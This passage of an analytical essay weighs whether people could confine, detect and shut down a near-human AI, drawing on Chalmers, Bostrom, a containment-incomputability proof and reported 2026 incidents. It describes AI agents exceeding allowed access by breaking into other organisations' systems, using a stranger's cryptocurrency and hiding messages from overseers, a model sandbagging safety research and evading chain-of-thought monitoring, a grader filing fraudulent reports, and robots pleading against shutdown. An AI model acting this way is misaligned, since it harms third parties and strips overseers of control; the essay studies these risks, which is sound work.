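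In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), Chalmers kept the ideal but called a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless". A system that has no effect on people is no use to them. To use it they must at least observe it, and what they learn can influence them, though they are also the people who can release it. A machine that could talk to them might describe the diseases it would cure if it had internet access. One that couldn't talk, but knew enough about people, could behave in a way that made an observer want to release it. Volunteers have role-played such "AI-box" conversations, with one person as the machine and another as its guard, but a game between two people is weak evidence about real machines.

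Chalmers concluded that a leakproof system must also keep information from getting in, since a machine that knew nothing about people would find it harder to manipulate them. Companies break this rule when they train today's language models on enormous amounts of human writing.

He thought that a superintelligence that wanted to leave a virtual world almost certainly would. He was more hopeful about the early stages, and thought it reasonable to expect at least an initial period in which people could study the machines without giving them control. A near-human machine would belong to those early stages, so his view favours the argument for suppression.

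Chalmers also noted that people could slow a simulation down while they decided what to do. He was reluctant to switch it off because that would be a form of genocide if the machines were conscious. Slowing a machine down could matter a great deal, because speed can make up for a lack of genius. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his captors, which gives him more than eleven days to think for every second of theirs. Vinge argued that over years of his own time, the prisoner could surely think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

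### A drug designed inside the box

Suppose a company keeps a near-human machine on computers with no network connection and asks it to design a drug for a kidney disease. The machine prints the structure of a molecule, instructions for making it and a plan for the trials. Chemists make the drug, doctors test it, a factory produces it and thousands of patients take it. The machine controlled only a printer, but it influenced all of these people because the chemists acted on the printout, as the company wanted them to.

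The chemists don't have to trust the machine, because they can test the molecule for toxicity as they would if a person had designed it. But many molecules might pass the tests, and the machine chooses which one the chemists see. It might pick a drug whose dose is so hard to set that hospitals need the machine's help with every patient, which would make it painful to switch off. It might say, truthfully, that its next drug would be better if it could see hospital records as they came in. Or it might design a good drug and the company might spend the profits on more computers for it, which would require no cunning from the machine and break no rule of confinement.

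Chalmers's ideal of confinement requires that nothing leak out, but the argument for suppression requires only that the machine keep needing people. A confined machine could influence a good deal of medicine and still depend completely on people, because that influence would not give it its own electricity supply.

The effect of confinement depends heavily on what people ask the machine for. If the company asked for a robot hand as good as a human one, a useful answer would remove one of the main obstacles that, in Timothy B. Lee's view, will keep AI dependent for decades. People would build the hands themselves, for ordinary commercial reasons. So confinement lengthens *T* only if people also refrain from using the machine to design replacements for the human labour it depends on. That seems hard to do, since those would be some of the most valuable designs it could produce.

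### Limiting what a machine can do or shaping what it wants

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the ways of controlling an advanced AI into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. A bank does both when it locks its vault and tries to hire honest staff.

Confinement is one kind of capability control. Another is "stunting", which means running the system on slow hardware or giving it little information. A third is "tripwires", which shut the system down automatically if it does something forbidden. Bostrom's example is a fake network socket that shuts the machine down if it tries to connect. He added that a tripwire achieves nothing if impatient managers simply switch the machine back on.

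Bostrom also discussed incentives, which could make a machine dependent on people even if it had its own power and chips. He imagined a machine that values secret codes, which people hand over one at a time and can quickly destroy. Each code provides 99% of the value the machine could still obtain. Suppose the machine has less than a 1% chance of losing the next code if it cooperates and at least a 2% chance if it rebels, and that after losing one code it would get nothing more. Cooperation is then worth more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, of the remaining value, even if no further codes follow. Rebellion is worth at most 98%, even if success would bring the machine everything it wants, so the machine cooperates, though the margin is very small.

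Bostrom saw several problems with this scheme. The machine might not trust people to keep giving it the codes, and people would have to be able to tell whether it had done what they wanted. The scheme also works only if somebody has made the machine want the codes, which is already motivation selection.

He called capability control "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure", partly because it makes the machine less useful. People would have to stunt the machine enough that it could not work out how to become more intelligent, but not so much that it was just ordinary software. He also doubted that physical isolation would be secure. A machine with no transmitter might still produce radio waves through the pattern of its computations. A metal cage would block them, but he took the example as a warning about weaknesses that nobody has yet thought of. Human guards are another weakness. Above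 all, confinement leaves the machine's goals unchanged, so people face the same danger when they let it out.

Bostrom held that people must have one method or the other in place before the system becomes superintelligent. This is because the machine might have a decisive advantage over them afterwards, according to a summary of his argument published by IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology.

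Much of this is less worrying for a near-human machine, which would be worse at finding hidden weaknesses and at persuading guards to release it. Confinement is temporary, but that matters little if it lasts until people know whether the machine is dangerous.

But near-human machines are not exempt from competition. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, points out that an unconfined AI could overtake a confined one as soon as somebody else was less careful. The notes add that this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI might be almost as useful as a free one or help people reach a safer position. A political scientist in the group complained that the other members kept writing "we" and "us". Politics always includes "them", he wrote, and even within one country security agencies keep secrets from each other and compete for money. His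 complaint seems right, because confining one laboratory's machine does not keep another laboratory's machine dependent.

### The theorem that containment is incomputable

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that confinement could not be mathematically guaranteed. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2021.

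The proof rests on the halting problem. Some programs eventually stop and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine which will happen for every program and every input. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". Either prediction would therefore be wrong.

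Alfonseca and his co-authors carry this result over to harm in five steps:

1. They define a procedure Harm(*R*, *D*), which takes a program *R* and its input *D*. It returns "true" if running the program on that input would harm people and "false" if it would not. It must always finish and always be right.
2. They define Control(*R*, *D*), which blocks the program if Harm returns "true" and lets it run otherwise.
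3. They describe a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program *M* and any input *I*. It first runs *M* on *I*, in isolation, so that this part hurts nobody. If *M* finishes, HaltHarm then does something that harms people.
4. HaltHarm therefore harms people if *M* finishes on *I*, and only then.
5. If Harm existed, anyone could apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether *M* finishes. That would solve the halting problem for every *M* and *I*, which is impossible. So Harm cannot exist.

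For example, a program might search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and release a poison if it finds one. Mathematicians believe no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. A perfect harm-checker would have to settle that question to determine whether the program would ever release the poison.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program, that its input may be as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. They conclude that no procedure can solve the containment problem, which they define as stopping the machine whenever it would do harm and letting it act otherwise.

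The theorem rules out a guard who stops every harmful program and lets every harmless one run. A guard could still stop every harmful program by blocking all programs. The theorem is thus a precise version of the trade-off between safety and usefulness that Chalmers described in words.

The proof also has very little to do with intelligence. HaltHarm could be a few lines long, and the same reasoning applies to the software on a phone. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, and that people are confident for practical purposes that nothing terrible will happen. They doubt that this confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and they may be right, but the theorem doesn't support that judgement.

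### Safe programs and switches that need no proof

A proof that no procedure works for all programs doesn't rule out proofs about particular ones. Alfonseca and colleagues give "busy beavers" as an example of a hard case. These are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. At the time of their paper, nobody could prove that roughly forty of the programs with five working states would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining case.

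Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, give the most direct reply. They agree that no single procedure can check every possible AI, but recommend building systems only from parts already proved safe, joined in ways that preserve the proof. They also want every system to be guaranteed to stop after a finite number of steps. Many neural networks already meet this condition for each output, because they produce it in a fixed number of operations.

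If such a network takes inputs of *L* bits, the question is decidable, because somebody could in principle check the network's output for all 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible inputs. Checking them all is impractical even for short inputs. With 300 bits, less than forty characters of ordinary text, there are more possible inputs than atoms in the observable universe.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the outputs through a second program, the judge, which replaces any output it rejects with a harmless default. If the judge is correct, nothing unacceptable gets out. They admit that the main difficulty is defining the judge. In the drug example, it would have to determine whether a new molecule will hurt patients years later, which the chemists don't know.

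Alfonseca and colleagues had already considered proofs about restricted programs, which engineers use in safety-critical work such as train scheduling. They thought the restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and poverty, where it needs information about the state of the world. This is plausible for a general-purpose machine but less convincing for one that only proves theorems, because a simple program can check a proof however clever or dishonest the machine that wrote it.

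People can also stop a program without deciding whether it is harmful. If an operator cuts the power every evening at six, every program on the machine stops, and no theorem about halting rules this out. The Control procedure has difficulty because it must judge a program correctly before the program starts. A time limit avoids this problem, but it also interrupts harmless work and cannot undo anything the program did before six.

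Waiting and watching is a poorer substitute. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), a recent paper on systems that approve or block the actions of AI agents, stresses that waiting can confirm that a program stops, but never that it will run forever. In the same way, operators who watch a program may catch it doing harm, but a clean record doesn't prove that it will continue to behave.

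### Whether anyone keeps capable systems confined

These limits would matter more if companies were trying hard to confine their best systems. Stuart Russell suggested in 2019 that if superintelligence were known to be ten years away, developers should build a machine that only answers questions and has no internet access. Companies instead sell models that search the web, run code, send messages and operate other software, because customers want machines that finish a job rather than describe how to do it. Some also let anyone download their models' files, as Alibaba has done with Qwen, which makes those models impossible to confine.

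Developers isolate some models during tests, although in 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked another company. Even when isolation works, it normally ends when the product goes on sale.

Societies can keep dangerous things locked up for a long time. Since the 1980s the only authorised stocks of the smallpox virus have been in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. But hardly anyone has a use for smallpox outside a laboratory, whereas most customers value an AI system because it can deal with their files, suppliers and the rest of the world.

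Confinement limits a machine's usefulness more for some kinds of work than for others. Bostrom noted that even an untrustworthy machine is useful for questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, and a company could sell mathematical proofs from a sealed room with little loss. Drugs take years to test, but drug companies have to test them anyway. However, a sealed machine can't run a warehouse or answer a customer's email, and a company that offered only sealed machines would lose this business to its competitors. A government laboratory might accept the loss, but commercial developers probably won't unless a law binds all of them, including those in other countries.

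It is therefore hard to count on confinement to lengthen *T*. People could still disconnect a running system from the internet when it began to worry them, but they would first have to notice a reason to worry.

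## Whether the danger would be recognised in time

People who can switch a machine off may still do so too late. Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), gave an early explanation of why in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued against the belief that people can interfere with a machine at any time simply because they made it. He granted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually, but they may understand it only after it has finished its task, just as a driver may react only after the car has hit the wall.

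Wiener wrote that people need information about what something is doing, as well as the power to change it, in order to control it. He compared people without that information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because his body does not tell him what position he is in. When a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". One of his examples is an automatic bottle factory set to produce as much as possible. Its owner could go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

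The factory in Wiener's example is not cleverer than its owner and does not deceive him, so the argument applies to a near-human machine as well as to a superintelligence. But the owner could have avoided the problem by counting the bottles in his warehouse, or by fitting a device that stopped the line at ten thousand. A danger is fairly easy to recognise when people know in advance what to count. They may not know what to count when a machine can do most kinds of mental work, and the machine may be able to influence whatever measure they choose.

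### Good behaviour as evidence

Wiener's factory owner lacks information because nobody collects it, whereas the machine Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* has a reason to withhold it. If a misaligned machine expects people to stop it once they learn its goals, it does better to behave well while it is weak and pursue those goals only when people can no longer stop it. Bostrom called this change of behaviour the "treacherous turn".

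Nick Bostrom imagined how people might miss the danger. For years, they watch self-driving cars crash less often as the software gets smarter, see the same pattern elsewhere, and conclude that more intelligence makes a machine safer. They then test a much more capable system in isolation, find that it behaves very well, and release it. Nobody in the story is especially careless. But their long record of good results doesn't rule out a misaligned machine, because one that was waiting until it could act freely would produce the same record.

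How much a clean record proves depends on how often a misaligned machine slips up. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a machine is misaligned. If a misaligned machine never makes a mistake under test, a thousand clean tests leave the estimate at 20%. If each test instead has an independent 1% chance of exposing a misaligned machine, such a machine has about a 37% chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>) of passing 100 tests, and a clean record would reduce the estimate to about 8%. After 500 clean tests, it would be below 0.2%. Even a small rate of error would therefore give people a good chance of recognising the danger, provided that the tests were independent. If the machine can tell when it is being tested, 500 tests may provide little more evidence than one.

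Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, answered Bostrom in 2015 with the opposite prediction, which he called the "sordid stumble". He expected a machine with bad values to reveal them before it became good enough at deception to hide them. Deceiving people consistently is hard because a machine has to understand what they would object to, know when they are watching and never contradict itself. If machines acquire these skills gradually, the early ones should try to deceive people and fail, and the failures would serve as warnings.

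Existing systems make visible mistakes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* mentions more than 100 solutions in METR's own tests that it judged to be cheating, and another 24 incidents from public documents, most of which it believes happened in real use. Companies sometimes act on such failures. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively, according to *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post that blames the company for training the model on users' thumbs-up ratings. People recognised this fault quickly, but according to the post they did not get rid of it, because the model went on doing harm after the update was withdrawn.

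A machine may not need superhuman ability to avoid Goertzel's stumble, because some people hide their disloyalty for years. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for almost nine years before his arrest in 1994. He was a mediocre officer who spent far more than his salary, but he passed two lie-detector tests in that time, even though the CIA knew it was losing agents and was looking for the cause.

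The CIA could not read Ames's thoughts, however, or test a thousand copies of him in fake situations. AI developers can do something like both. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in a "chain of thought" that people or other programs can check. If these large advantages last, a near-human machine should be easier to catch than a human spy.

There are signs that tests and chain-of-thought monitoring may not remain reliable. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that short tests can miss behaviour that appears only over long tasks or repeated interactions, and that future models may learn to leave things out of their chains of thought. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's findings that its new model GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested, and was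 better in some tests at evading monitoring of its chain of thought.

*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, describes a subtler problem that OpenAI had already found with the model. On safety research, it abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. On matched coding tasks from OpenAI, it met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the task was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as work on making AI more capable. In most of the original sessions, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's automatic monitors did not flag the behaviour.

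This apparent concealment may not have been planned. A researcher quoted in the same post said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks suspicious and did not want to refuse openly. People at OpenAI first noticed the underperformance because the work was oddly bad, so a machine that hides its aims in this way risks being investigated.

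OpenAI reported a more encouraging result in a post on 3 December. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the company accepts that a model can pass its safety tests and behave differently in use. But it also found that the models that reasoned most about how they were being graded heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. A machine waiting for a chance to escape human control would heed them more often in tests, though none of these models had yet had a realistic chance to escape.

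### Carlsmith's estimate

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems would cause a catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that make plans, understand how power would help them carry those plans out, and outperform the best people at some important kinds of work. He divided the estimate into six steps, and the probability of each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened.

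| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are technically possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong reasons to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power against their makers' wishes are much harder to build than tempting ones that would | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use do seek it, with damage of around a trillion dollars | 65% | 14% |
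| These failures grow until almost all of humanity has lost power for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10% in 2022.

The fifth step is closest to the argument about suppression. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that the failures would keep growing despite everything people did to correct them. He thought that failures in weaker systems might well warn people, but that people could recognise the problem without solving it. A company might, for example, train away the behaviour it had seen without removing the cause.

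The product depends heavily on this step. Replacing the 40% with 10% would lower the product to about 1.3%, while replacing it with 90% would raise the product to nearly 12%. Carlsmith's figures are careful guesses, and nobody has a set of past cases from which to calculate better ones.

The 40% is also not quite the chance that people would fail to notice the danger. By the time the fifth step begins, the failures have already done enormous damage, which would be hard to overlook. People may have seen the danger but lacked the will or the means to stop it. The figure also leaves out cases where early recognition works. If a laboratory notices a small failure and repairs it properly, there may never be a trillion-dollar failure, and that possibility lowers the fourth figure rather than the fifth. Someone who thinks early warnings work well could therefore accept Carlsmith's 40% and still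 put the total much lower.

His 60% is nevertheless a useful check on the argument that somebody would obviously turn the computers off. He expected people to resist, but he was far less confident than those who make that argument.

### How long it took to notice in 2026

In 2026 several companies found that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. These incidents provide the first real evidence of how quickly people notice when an AI agent does this. None of the agents was a near-human machine trying to take power, but the developers were well placed to watch them, and most had good reason to.

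The largest incident was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a detailed timeline. In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got around the blocks on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic also reported break-ins by its models during testing. Google confirmed a case of its own in September.

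| Incident | Began | Developer noticed | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | Alert on 19 July; traced to the attack on 20 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Late September; government notified on 10 September |
| Anthropic's evaluations | April | By 30 July | 30 July |
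| Google's evaluations | May | By September | September |

The dates that begin with "by" are the latest possible ones, and the companies may have known earlier.

The public heard about the attack on Hugging Face before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face's security team had already detected and stopped the activity on its systems when OpenAI got in touch. One might expect the victim to notice first, since a company watches its own servers more closely than it watches what its tests do to other people's.

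In the Medicare case, nobody noticed for weeks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from government emails. During a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, up to 55 days after it happened. It emailed the Australian agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 29 days later. The message went to an address for tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email.

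The 29 days seem to have been partly due to policy. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that OpenAI publishes cases affecting other organisations more slowly, for security reasons. Delaying publication until the government has fixed a security flaw in its website is reasonable, but this hardly explains the delay in telling the government.

The time people take to recognise the danger, *r*, depends on who has to act. If the developer is willing to stop the machine, *r* ends when the developer recognises the danger. If the developer is reluctant, somebody outside the company has to make the developer act, and *r* ends when that outsider finds out. The claim that *societies* would shut down a dangerous machine often depends on these outsiders. In the Medicare case, the developer's *r* was at most 55 days and the Australian government's was about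 85 days.

### Signs that people saw and did not understand

OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack on Hugging Face nine days after the attack began, but recognition was slower than that suggests. According to OpenAI, an agent left its first message for other agents on 12 May, in a shared store of software that agents under test were never supposed to use in that way. Within two weeks agents had also found a way onto the internet, and an internal team saw some of this in late May. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack 69 days after that first message.

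There were more warnings in between. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff who investigated found agents using their message board to move through OpenAI's network. Axios reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity brought down the software store. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, unintentionally erasing the message board, and the evaluations resumed. The agents had built another board by 8 July. The managers in charge of the response did not know how important the earlier observations were, and OpenAI has since admitted that it could have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

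OpenAI had what Wiener called muscles and nerves, the means to act and to detect trouble, but the messages did not reach the people who made the decisions. They treated the incident as a security fault that could be fixed by closing a hole, and did not see that the agents would look for another. Some of the agents had written in plain English that what they were doing was probably unauthorised, but it seems nobody was reading those notes at the time.

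Outsiders have since found activity that OpenAI missed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, discovered in September that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and apparently probed the company's network as early as 13 May. There is no evidence that this earlier attempt succeeded. OpenAI had already disclosed part of the activity, but he and other researchers thought it went further than OpenAI had described. In another case, involving a software library called RubyGems, two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's employees learned their agents were responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, did.

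The scale of the attack also took time to emerge. METR found that about 700 agents took part, rather than the one or two people had supposed, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR investigated with Redwood Research, another safety group, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The most detailed independent study therefore does not cover the warnings of May and June.

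By mid-October, OpenAI's public list had grown to 19 incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that most of them happened in May or June and that OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. One agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency on 26 June, after considering whether this was allowed. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

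Some incidents reached the public late because OpenAI did not think they were important. Its agents had also been active on a disused German wiki, which the company acknowledged after others had reported it. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI says that it had considered the case similar to ones it had already shared, and that neither it nor anybody else had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI published such a standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September.

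### Two readings of the same record

Taken at face value, the record gives some support to people who expect early warnings. The agents made many mistakes and left traces everywhere. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own servers without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI then locked away the model mainly responsible and later paused some of its training. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the effect of the Medicare incident "relatively minor". OpenAI found no sign that the agent had looked at patients' records. These are the clumsy failures in weaker systems that Goertzel's view predicts, and they alarmed people who had the power to act.

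Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, doubts that they were a warning of that kind. In *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, a Reason article criticising a bill on emergency shutdown, he describes the attacker of Hugging Face as "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it". His argument has considerable merit. In a test, OpenAI had told its models to find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had removed some of the safeguards that normally stop them. The models attacked Hugging Face in search of the answers to the test. Nothing suggests that they were trying to survive or to gain power for its own sake.

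But the instruction covered the software in the test, and the models knew that Hugging Face belonged to someone else. Many of them already had the right answer and carried on because they wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they got it. Thierer spoke in July, before the Medicare incident became public. His description fits that case badly, since the agent's task was to look up spending figures and nobody had asked it to break into anything.

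Even if Thierer is right about the motive, his account suggests that the danger would be harder to recognise. When a machine causes harm by pursuing its assigned task too eagerly, people may mistake the early signs for good performance. Axios reports that during training, OpenAI's models were sometimes rewarded for completing a task even though they had used forbidden methods. The AI model that graded the hospital-beds research did not consistently object to how the agent had obtained its data, and Forlini reports that on 6 October another automated grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own. A developer that uses one AI to monitor another therefore has to look for faults in both.

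The incidents also support a less comfortable reading. Nobody caught any of the four immediately, even though the developers owned the computers, kept the records and could read much of the agents' reasoning. The agents did little to hide beyond using channels that nobody was watching. A machine trying to conceal its aims would presumably take longer to catch. The table also covers only incidents that somebody eventually found. If others remain undiscovered, their delays are longer than any of these and still growing.

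The developers may get better at this. OpenAI says it now monitors all its training and evaluation runs for misaligned behaviour. The grader's false reports of 6 October were on its public list by 16 October, much faster than in the spring. But this is weak evidence of improvement, because an October incident that took months to discover could not have been on the list yet.

The incidents make it quite likely that people would notice something wrong before a clumsy near-human machine could sustain itself. They give much less reason to think that people would understand what they had noticed, or that people would notice a machine that waited for a good moment to act.

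### What a delay costs

The harm done by late recognition depends on how fast the machine's position improves in the meantime. Let its *reach* be the number of computers it can use, or some similar measure. If its reach doubles every *D* days, a delay of *L* days multiplies it by

2<sup>*L*/*D*</sup>.

If *D* is 7, a delay of 9 days, about as long as OpenAI took to trace the attack on Hugging Face, would multiply the machine's reach by about 2.4. People prepared for the original problem could probably deal with one that was two or three times as large. A delay of 90 days, slightly longer than the Australian government waited, would multiply the machine's reach by about 7,400, making the problem about 3,000 times as large as it would be after 9 days.

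The weekly doubling is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. If reach doubled every 30 days, it would grow 8-fold in 90 days. If it doubled every day, it would grow 512-fold in 9 days.

For short periods, software can spread much faster than this. Slammer, a computer worm released in 2003, doubled about every eight and a half seconds at first and infected most vulnerable computers within ten minutes. The OpenAI agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's main servers. If they started with one and reached 41 over the three days of the attack, their access doubled about every 13 hours.

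Neither example lasted long. Slammer ran out of vulnerable computers, and Hugging Face removed the agents. Slammer was also only a few hundred bytes, perhaps a billionth the size of a capable AI model. A machine that began with 100 suitable chips and doubled every week would need about 740,000 after 90 days. At two dollars an hour per chip, someone would have to pay more than $35 million a day in rent. If the machine stole the computing time instead, the chips' owners would have slower service and larger electricity bills.

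Rapid growth also tends to be noticed. A program on three computers can go unnoticed for months, but if it is on thirty thousand, at least one administrator is much more likely to become suspicious. The formula uses a fixed delay before people notice, however large the machine has grown. A machine that understood that rapid growth attracts attention might choose to grow slowly, and then the multiplier would be small.

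A delay does little damage unless the problem is growing. The Medicare agent's activity went unreported for 84 days. If its reach had doubled every week, it would have grown 4,096-fold in those twelve weeks, but it apparently did not grow at all. The agent had looked for some figures and finished its task, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had kept any access to the portal.

Growth in reach also has to be compared with people's ability to respond. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the danger as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They point out that neither side of the gap has an agreed unit of measurement, and that a widening gap does not prove that control has failed, because the existing safeguards may have been stronger than necessary. A machine that has grown a hundredfold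 inside one company's data centre may be no harder to switch off than before, while one that has grown threefold across three countries may be much harder.

Weekly doubling is least plausible for the things a machine would need to stop depending on people. Nobody can double the number of chip factories, mines or power stations in a week. If a machine's stock of robots doubled every year, which would still be very fast, it would grow by about 19% during a 90-day delay. If the machine depended on people for five years, that delay would take up about 5% of the period. Delays like those of 2026 would therefore leave most of the period for deciding and acting, unless the machine had used them to spread to computers that its developer could not switch off.

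## Whether people and governments would want to stop it

Once people recognise a danger, somebody with power over the machine still has to decide to act. The Will premise is that they would, and that *d*, the time they take to decide, would be short enough. The premise has to hold for very different people, from a technician who can switch the machine off to a president who can order a reluctant company to do so.

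### Prejudice against robots

People who expect societies to suppress a machine sometimes assume that everyone will dislike it. The psychologists Eric Vanman and Arvid Kappas gave this some support in *Danger, Will Robinson!* (2019), a review of research on social robots, which are designed to interact with people. They predicted that people would treat robots as an out-group, as "them" rather than "us", and show them the prejudice that out-groups usually face.

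Attitudes to robots resemble attitudes to immigrants. People worry that robots will take their jobs and that very humanlike robots threaten what makes humans special. They also tend to be more negative about robots that seem autonomous or sentient. In a 2015 study by Dražen Brščić and colleagues, children in a Japanese shopping mall bullied a robot when few adults were nearby, and carried on after it asked them to stop.

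Prejudice against machines is unlikely to lead to a shutdown on its own. Prejudice against a group has rarely stopped people from profiting from its work, and employers have often hired immigrants they despised. Similarly, prejudice might stop an AI agent from opening a bank account but not persuade its owner to give up the revenue it brings in. Most of the research is also about robots with bodies, whereas people who deal with an AI agent by email may not know that it is a machine.

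However, Vanman and Kappas also wrote that as robots become more like people, people may feel more empathy for them and treat them more like members of their own group. People might therefore be less willing to shut down a near-human machine that was good company.

### Switching off a robot that begs

Some experiments have measured what people do when they can switch a robot off. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. The robot gave either good or bad advice, in either an agreeable or a pushy way.

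The instructions warned participants that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality for ever. When the experimenter gave the order over a walkie-talkie, the robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed down as the participant turned the dial. Forty-nine people took part, but a software error and other irregularities left 38 for the analysis. All 38 switched the robot off. The average time they took, from the instruction to the dial's "off" position, depended on how the robot had behaved:

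| | Agreeable robot | Pushy robot |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice | 34.5 seconds | 15.3 seconds |
| Bad advice | 17.7 seconds | 11.8 seconds |

Each group had only 8 or 11 people, and Bartneck and colleagues advise great care with the results. The most important result for the Will premise is that nobody refused. Even the longest average delay was about half a minute, which is trivial if the period of dependence lasts for years.

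People found it easier to refuse in an experiment reported in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018). The 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that an experimenter secretly controlled from another room. Each participant planned a week with the robot and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot was chatty with some participants, claiming to have eaten a pizza as big as itself, and kept to the task with others.

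A voice over the loudspeakers then told the participants that they could switch the robot off if they wanted to. In 43 cases the robot objected: it said it was scared and asked them not to. Thirteen of these 43 people left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Among those who switched it off, people who had heard the objection hesitated for 10 seconds on average, and the others for less than 5. Whether the robot had been chatty made no significant difference to how many people left it on.

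Some of those who left the robot on felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, worried about doing something wrong, or pointed out that they had a choice. Thirteen out of 43 is 30%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be between about 19% and 45%.

The two experiments differed in many ways, but much of the difference in results may be because Bartneck's participants were ordered to switch the robot off, while Horstmann's were only invited to. Horstmann and colleagues describe earlier studies that fit this explanation. In one, every participant followed instructions to give a robot the strongest available electric shock, while only 40% did so in the comparable experiment where a person pretended to be shocked. In another, everyone obeyed an instruction to smash a small robot with a hammer. An organisation that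 wants its staff to be able to stop a machine would therefore do well to order them to shut it down rather than leave the choice to them.

Prejudice may also make people less responsive to a machine's pleading. Among Horstmann's participants with strongly negative attitudes to robots, the robot's objection did not significantly affect how long they hesitated.

How much a 30% refusal rate matters depends on how the controls work. Suppose three operators each have an independent 30% chance of refusing to stop the machine. If any one of them can stop it, it keeps running only when all three refuse, which happens 2.7% of the time. If all three have to agree, they stop it about 34% of the time. A company that requires several signatures to prevent accidental shutdowns therefore gives each sympathetic operator a veto.

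Neither robot threatened anyone, and people would presumably be less lenient with a dangerous one. But Nao had only a short script, and people had spent only ten minutes with it, whereas a near-human machine could plead at length with someone it had worked with for years.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

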